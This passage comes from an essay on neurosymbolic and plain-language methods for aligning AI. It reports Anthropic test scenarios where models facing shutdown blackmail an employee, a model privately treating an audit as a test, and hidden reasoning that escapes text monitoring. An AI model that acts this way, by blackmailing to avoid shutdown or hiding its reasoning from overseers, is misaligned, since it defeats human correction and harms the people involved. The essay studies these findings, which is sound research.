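Kestel and Kern found no notable difference between the two corrected networks. Their comparison was a small illustration on one data set, with a crude counterpart that differed only in its recorded race, but it is the most direct evidence on the question. It suggests that fairness improves because the training objective includes fairness, and that the logical notation matters little.

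Kestel and Kern claim that the advantage of logic is convenience, because a user can add another requirement as a formula without working out a new penalty. They also point out that the trained network is still a black box. They describe ProbLog4Fairness, a 2026 method by Adriaensen and colleagues that keeps its logic program after training. The user states how the data came to be biased, for example because past officials marked some good applicants as bad. The program uses this account to guide training and can also correct the network's predictions when it is in use. Other people can dispute the assumption about the bias because it is stated explicitly.

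### Choosing between definitions

Logic can express many definitions of fairness, but the user has to choose which one to impose. Besides demographic parity, two common definitions are equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in each group, and predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable in each group.

If the bank in the earlier example approves exactly the people who would repay, 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, its model makes no mistakes. It therefore satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity, but its disparate impact is 0.6. To reach demographic parity with as few errors as possible, the bank could approve 40 people from each group. It would then refuse ten men who would have repaid and approve ten women who would not. Only 80 per cent of the creditworthy men would get a loan, against all the creditworthy women, which violates equalised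 odds. All the approved men would repay, but only 75 per cent of the approved women would, which violates predictive parity.

Kestel and Kern summarise proofs that these definitions exclude one another except in special cases, such as when both groups have the same underlying rate of repayment. If a user adds all three as rules, an LTN will reach a compromise that depends on the weights. It will output a truth value for that compromise, but the value will not show that the rules could never all hold.

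The choice depends on facts and values that are not in the formulas. If the repayment records are accurate and the bank wants to judge applicants by their likely behaviour, equalised odds is the more natural requirement. If women repay less often because earlier discrimination reduced their incomes, someone may reasonably want equal approval rates despite the errors. Others may object that lending to people who cannot repay does not help them.

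### Fairness as a stand-in for alignment

The reviewer who found the step from fairness and explanation to value alignment too big also asked what the two have in common. Wagner replied that they share a mechanism, in which the user extracts knowledge from a network and adds constraints to it, and that the same procedure can explain and revise any model through its concepts.

In the published paper, Wagner and Garcez concede that alignment involves values other than fairness, such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm. They still call the connection between fairness and explanation fundamental to alignment, and hope that repeated revision will bring a system closer to human values.

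The concession is right, but the reply addresses only half of the objection. The shared mechanism shows that one tool can serve two purposes, but it does not show that those purposes together amount to alignment. Adding more values does not solve this problem either, because each one must be defined before anyone can write it as a rule. Fairness is an unusually favourable case because it has precise measures and public data, but people still have to choose between conflicting definitions of it. Autonomy and the avoidance of harm have no agreed formulas.

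## Deciding whether to use the method on a large language model

Wagner and Garcez tested their method on classifiers, but they presented it as an alternative to how companies align large language models. A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, instead of choosing from a short list of labels. People also have no agreed formula for much of what they want from it, such as honesty. Whether to use the method on a language model depends on what it would replace and which of its steps still work.

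### The objections to preference training

When Wagner and Garcez wrote, the standard way to align a language model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(people choose A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the probability that A is preferred to B is σ(1), or about 0.73. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then makes the language model more likely to give answers with high scores.

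Wagner and Garcez call this method unethical and ineffective. They write that it exploits labellers in poor countries and exposes them to hate speech and child abuse material for many hours a day, with untested effects on their mental health. They also object that it treats alignment as an afterthought, once the model has learned from masses of unchecked data, and that it is unsustainable at scale. Garcez repeated the last point in 2025, arguing that repairing a model case by case costs too much because the data contain too many exceptions.

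The harm to labellers is a serious objection, but using logic doesn't remove the harm. Someone who wants a concept probe for hate speech still has to collect examples of it, although a few hundred may be enough. The second objection also applies to the zebra demonstration, because GoogLeNet was fully trained before anyone queried it. A knowledge base also accumulates exceptions, such as the quagga rule.

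Preference training has another weakness that supports the case for symbols. A comparison records which answer the labeller preferred but not why. A labeller who prefers an answer because it is honest gives the same label as one who prefers it because it is short. Marra and colleagues make the related point that preferences act on behaviour and don't ensure that a model's internal symbols acquire their intended meaning.

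### Does the correction have to be in logic?

A language model already takes in and puts out symbols, namely words. Wagner and Garcez consider this insufficient because natural language is informal and ambiguous. For example, "do not give medical or legal advice without a source" could require a source for both kinds of advice or only for legal advice. A formula has to settle the question:

∀x: medical(x) ∨ legal(x) → source(x)

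The examples used to ground medical(x), not the formula, determine whether "drink plenty of water" is medical advice, and the people who choose those examples still have to interpret the word "medical". Logic removes ambiguity from the structure of an instruction but not from its predicates, and most disagreement about values is about the predicates.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) defends a weaker position. It argues that AI systems need to communicate with people in symbols people already understand, whatever the systems use for their own reasoning. Otherwise people would have to learn to read a network's internal representations, or exchange raw data such as images and videos with the system, which would overload them. Wagner and Garcez cite this argument and also require a formal logical language, but the argument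 doesn't depend on that requirement.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe two systems that work without it. In one, a user asks why the system chose its plan instead of the one the user expected. A program samples the system's behaviour and looks for an explanation in the user's concepts, such as a condition that the expected plan fails to meet. It lowers its confidence to allow for errors in the concept classifiers, and if it finds no explanation, it infers that the vocabulary may lack a concept. The zebra queries have neither safeguard. In the other, EXPAND, a user names the objects that matter for an action, and an object detector finds the corresponding pixels.

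A reviewer of the 2024 paper asked its authors, "do you really need FOL here ?", meaning first-order logic. Wagner replied that they had shortened the passages on communication theory and clarified the reference to logic. The published paper defends first-order logic as a way to refine and evaluate queries systematically, but does not compare it with anything simpler. The zebra and quagga rules each have one variable and one "for every", so a table of concept values for each picture would work just as well. First-order logic becomes useful for rules that compare several things, such as the fairness rule, which compares pairs of women and men.

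### What training in plain language achieves

The strongest evidence for plain language comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to stop older versions from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent learns that an employee is about to shut it down and finds emails revealing the employee's affair, which it could use for blackmail. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of harmful actions over three such tests.

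| Further training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

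Showing the model the reasons for good behaviour helped much more than showing it the behaviour, which helped only a little. The most impressive result came from the advice conversations, which are very unlike the test because the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to discuss it. Claude generated these conversations and then rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19 per cent.

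Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The same experiments show that a single measure of alignment can mislead. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. A rule's truth value can likewise rise because of a change that has little effect elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues add that their tests cover a finite set of failures and that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models.

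Seven months after this training succeeded, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Plain-language training has the best results so far on broad behaviour, but nobody can yet rely on it to generalise.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor a model only by reading its text will therefore miss more of its reasoning. This is a good argument for methods that examine the network's activations, whether or not they use logic.

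### Finding the concepts

Concept probes work on language models much as they do on image classifiers, with passages of text instead of pictures. Because a language model produces separate activations for every token, the user also has to choose which activations to probe. A probe for "legal text" could use the last token's activations or their average over the passage, and the two may give different values.

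A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without being given a list. It is a small network that describes a layer's activations z as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

f = ReLU(Wz + b), ẑ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, f lists how strongly each direction is present, and ẑ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with the directions in D kept at a fixed length. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many directions at once.

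Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). People name these directions "French", "legal" and "apology" after reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 of "French" plus 1.6 of "legal", but they also equal 2 of "apology". With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the first description and 0.20 for the second, so training favours "apology", even if the passage is a French contract.

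The sparser description is often easier to name, but it isn't necessarily the one the network uses. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of sparse autoencoders in general in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A feature can help reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the computation. Using a feature as a predicate also requires converting its value, which might be 2, to a truth value between 0 and 1. The sensible way to choose the conversion is to test it on labelled passages, which brings back some of the work the autoencoder was supposed to save.

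Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used ordinary prose instead of a list of directions. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. The team used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it represented the situation as a test, although its output did not mention this.

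This is a serious alternative to logical queries, because the auditor doesn't have to think of the right question first. However, the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Free text is also harder to compare between two versions of a model than the truth value of a fixed formula. An auditor could use the descriptions to form a suspicion, as Wagner uses LIME, and then test it with a probe.

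Two leading interpretability teams have turned away from trying to explain a whole network. Lindsey describes Anthropic's shift from decomposing models into interpretable parts to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). These shifts are a reason against trying to extract a complete set of rules from a language model, but not against asking ten specific questions about one.

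### Why honesty is harder than stripes

Anyone can look at a photograph and say whether the animal has stripes. Honesty depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes, which the text doesn't show:

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes it | Honest and correct | Honest mistake |
| The speaker disbelieves it | Attempted lie that happens to be true | Ordinary lie |

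Suppose someone fits an honesty probe with true and false statements about geography, all on facts the model knows. In these examples, every true statement is honest and every false one is dishonest. A probe that detects truth instead of honesty would classify them all correctly, but would then misclassify every honest mistake. To collect examples where truth and honesty differ, the user needs to know what the model believes, which is what the probe was meant to reveal.

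Whether a text is deceptive also depends on context. A false sentence in a story is not a lie, and a list of true sentences can be deceptive if it leaves something out. The picture-editing test has no clean equivalent for text, because turning a lie into an honest answer also changes the facts it states, and probably its length and tone.

People also disagree more about values than about everyday concepts. Kambhampati and colleagues expect crowdsourced labels to be good enough for everyday concepts, since most people use the words for them in the same way, but not for specialised concepts. More labels may not solve the problem. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) cites Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, which predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases.

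### Language models with built-in concepts

According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a language model's core design. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a strict concept bottleneck may discard information that the listed concepts don't capture. This makes it a poor fit for a language model, because almost any detail of a text can affect the next word.

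Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs, therefore combines named concepts with an unnamed part that carries the remaining information. It has 8 billion parameters and is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens instead of predicting them strictly in order. The team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to label passages with these concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens.

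The concept layer sits just before the final step, which gives every possible token a score. The layer adds up its parts, so each score splits exactly into contributions from those parts. In an invented example, the word "court" scores 4.0, with 2.1 from "law", 0.7 from "sport" and 1.2 from everything unnamed. Setting "law" to zero would lower the score to 1.9 without retraining. The model also lets users trace an output to words in the prompt and to similar training data.

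The method adds little overhead. The concept layer accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would take up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model. They trained models with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately. Steerling-8B was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and then another 150 billion. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

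This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants named concepts in a language model, but the exact breakdown covers only the last step. It shows that "law" contributed 2.1, but not how the earlier layers computed that the passage was about law. The unnamed part can also carry information about a concept that the user has switched off, as side channels do in image models. Madsen and colleagues train the named and unnamed parts to stay separate, which should reduce this problem but does not rule it out.

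### Writing rules and training them in

To write a rule for a language model, the user first has to decide what x stands for. If x is a single token, a program can block every token that would break the rule, which works well for code syntax. If x is a whole answer, as in "every medical claim has a source", a classifier has to read the finished text and assign the truth value.

That makes training harder, because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step and an ordinary gradient can't pass through it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by using the truth value as a reward. The formula then replaces the learned reward model, and the language model can exploit errors in the classifier just as it could exploit errors in the reward model. Marra and colleagues list other ways to train a network on feedback from a symbolic program that isn't differentiable, so the lack of differentiability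 is not the main obstacle.

A rule about internal features avoids the discrete step but can damage the concepts. Suppose someone wants the model to assert only what it believes, and has a probe for each:

∀x: asserts(x) → believes(x)

For a lie, the values might be 0.95 for "asserts" and 0.10 for "believes". The Reichenbach implication gives 1 − 0.95 + 0.095, or about 0.15. Its gradient is −0.90 for "asserts" and 0.95 for "believes", and after the sigmoid the gradient on the "believes" score is twice as large as the one on the "asserts" score. Training would therefore do more to make the model appear to believe the lie than to stop the model from telling it. As with the quagga rule, holding "believes" constant removes only the direct gradient on its score.

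Concepts can also guide fine-tuning without a formula. Suppose a company trains a model on helpful customer-service conversations that are full of flattery. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents flattery, the program can replace the activations z with z − (z · v)v during training. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (1, 2), the product z · v is 2.2 and the new activations are (−0.32, 0.24), which have no component along v. The model then has less opportunity to learn flattery, but if v also represents friendliness, the model has less opportunity to learn that too.

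*From Found to Designed* notes growing interest in concept-level training objectives. Steerling-8B shows that such an objective can work throughout the training of an 8-billion-parameter model, but not that a rule added afterwards would correct the model without damaging something else.

### Moral reasoning outside the model

In January 2026, Jahn and colleagues presented GRACE, a system that leaves the language model's weights unchanged and puts the moral reasoning in a separate program. They object to designs in which one network decides both how to reach a goal and what is morally allowed, because nobody can then inspect or dispute the moral reasoning. They also reject fixed rule books, which would have to anticipate every situation.

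One example is a therapy assistant built on a language model. When a patient hints at self-harm, a moral module determines which types of action are permissible, such as assessing the risk, using deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) and an explicit store of reasons. The language model then writes the reply, and a guard blocks it if it does not fit a permitted type of action.

People revise the system through a moral advisor, who could be a user or a committee of experts. The advisor's feedback always states that the reply was not permissible in this situation, why it was not, and what type of action the advisor expected instead. The moral module applies the reason to similar cases in future. The reason gives the module more information than a preference label would, and Kutasov and colleagues' results also suggest that reasons are worth supplying.

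Grounding the symbols is still difficult. Someone has to decide whether "How have you been sleeping?" counts as assessing the risk of self-harm, and a guard that misclassifies the question will enforce the wrong thing. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching words to types of action is not trivial. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations, one of which uses a language model, but their paper illustrates the design with scenarios and leaves empirical evaluation for later. GRACE is a promising design for settings where experts need to dispute decisions, but there is little evidence so far about how well it works.

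### How much of the cycle works at scale

Wagner and Garcez left adapting the method to language models for further research. In a 2025 essay, Garcez wrote that extracting knowledge from a network that large is daunting and may be impossible. He proposed extracting rules from small parts of a network while it is still learning, reasoning about them, and then resuming training. He also suggested that models combining text and images may be easier to explain, because the text and images can help ground each other.

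Garcez expects symbolic rules to stop errors from building up over long chains of reasoning. They prevent errors in the reasoning itself, but errors in the rules can still build up. If each of 20 extracted rules matches the network 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 20 match it only 82 per cent of the time.

Marra and colleagues, summarising a workshop in October 2026, see a different role for symbolic methods. Frontier models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers, both to answer questions and as a source of training feedback. The workshop's participants thought symbolic methods could also help with efficiency, constraints, certification and explanation. In the existing uses, the symbolic program works alongside the model and checks something with an exact definition, so nobody has to locate a concept in the model's weights.

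The individual steps of the neurosymbolic cycle have all reached language models in some form:

| Step | Demonstration | Difference from the original method |
|---|---|---|
| Ground the concepts | Madsen and colleagues: 33,000 concepts in an 8-billion-parameter model | Concepts built in from the start |
| Question the network | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: audit of Claude Opus 4.6 | Descriptions in prose, with no truth values |
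| Write a revision | Jahn and colleagues: feedback with reasons, in a proof of concept | Changes a separate program, not the network |
| Train it in | Kutasov and colleagues: Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards | Plain language, with no formulas |
| Check the result | Kutasov and colleagues: separate tests and audits | Tests behaviour, not concepts |

None of these projects joins the steps into the full loop. Steerling-8B comes closest, since a user can trace an output to a concept, look up similar training data and correct the behaviour. But the correction adjusts a concept while the model is in use, and the user doesn't state it as a logical rule or train it into the weights.

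### Choosing by type of problem

- **The output has to meet an exact standard**, such as valid code or a correct proof. Use a checker or solver, and feed its verdicts back into training if the model fails often.
- **Some action must never happen**, such as a payment without approval. Put a guard outside the model and test how reliably it recognises the action.
- **The failure already has a good benchmark**, as flattery and deception do. Start with ordinary further training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten such failures. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger.
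- **The model needs good judgement in situations nobody has listed.** Train it on reasons and varied documents in plain language, then audit it in situations unlike the training.
- **The model may be hiding something.** Use probes or descriptions of its activations, and keep their readings out of the training objective so that they stay reliable.
- **You are training a new model and want to adjust named concepts later.** Consider building them in, as in Steerling-8B, and check how much information bypasses them.
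- **Experts need to see and dispute moral decisions in one profession.** A separate moral module like the one in GRACE suits this, but run a pilot first.
- **The task is a narrow classification with a few concepts that people can point to.** This is where Wagner and Garcez's method fits best. The classifier could be a filter that screens a language model's inputs or outputs, which would bring the method to language models without applying it to the model itself.
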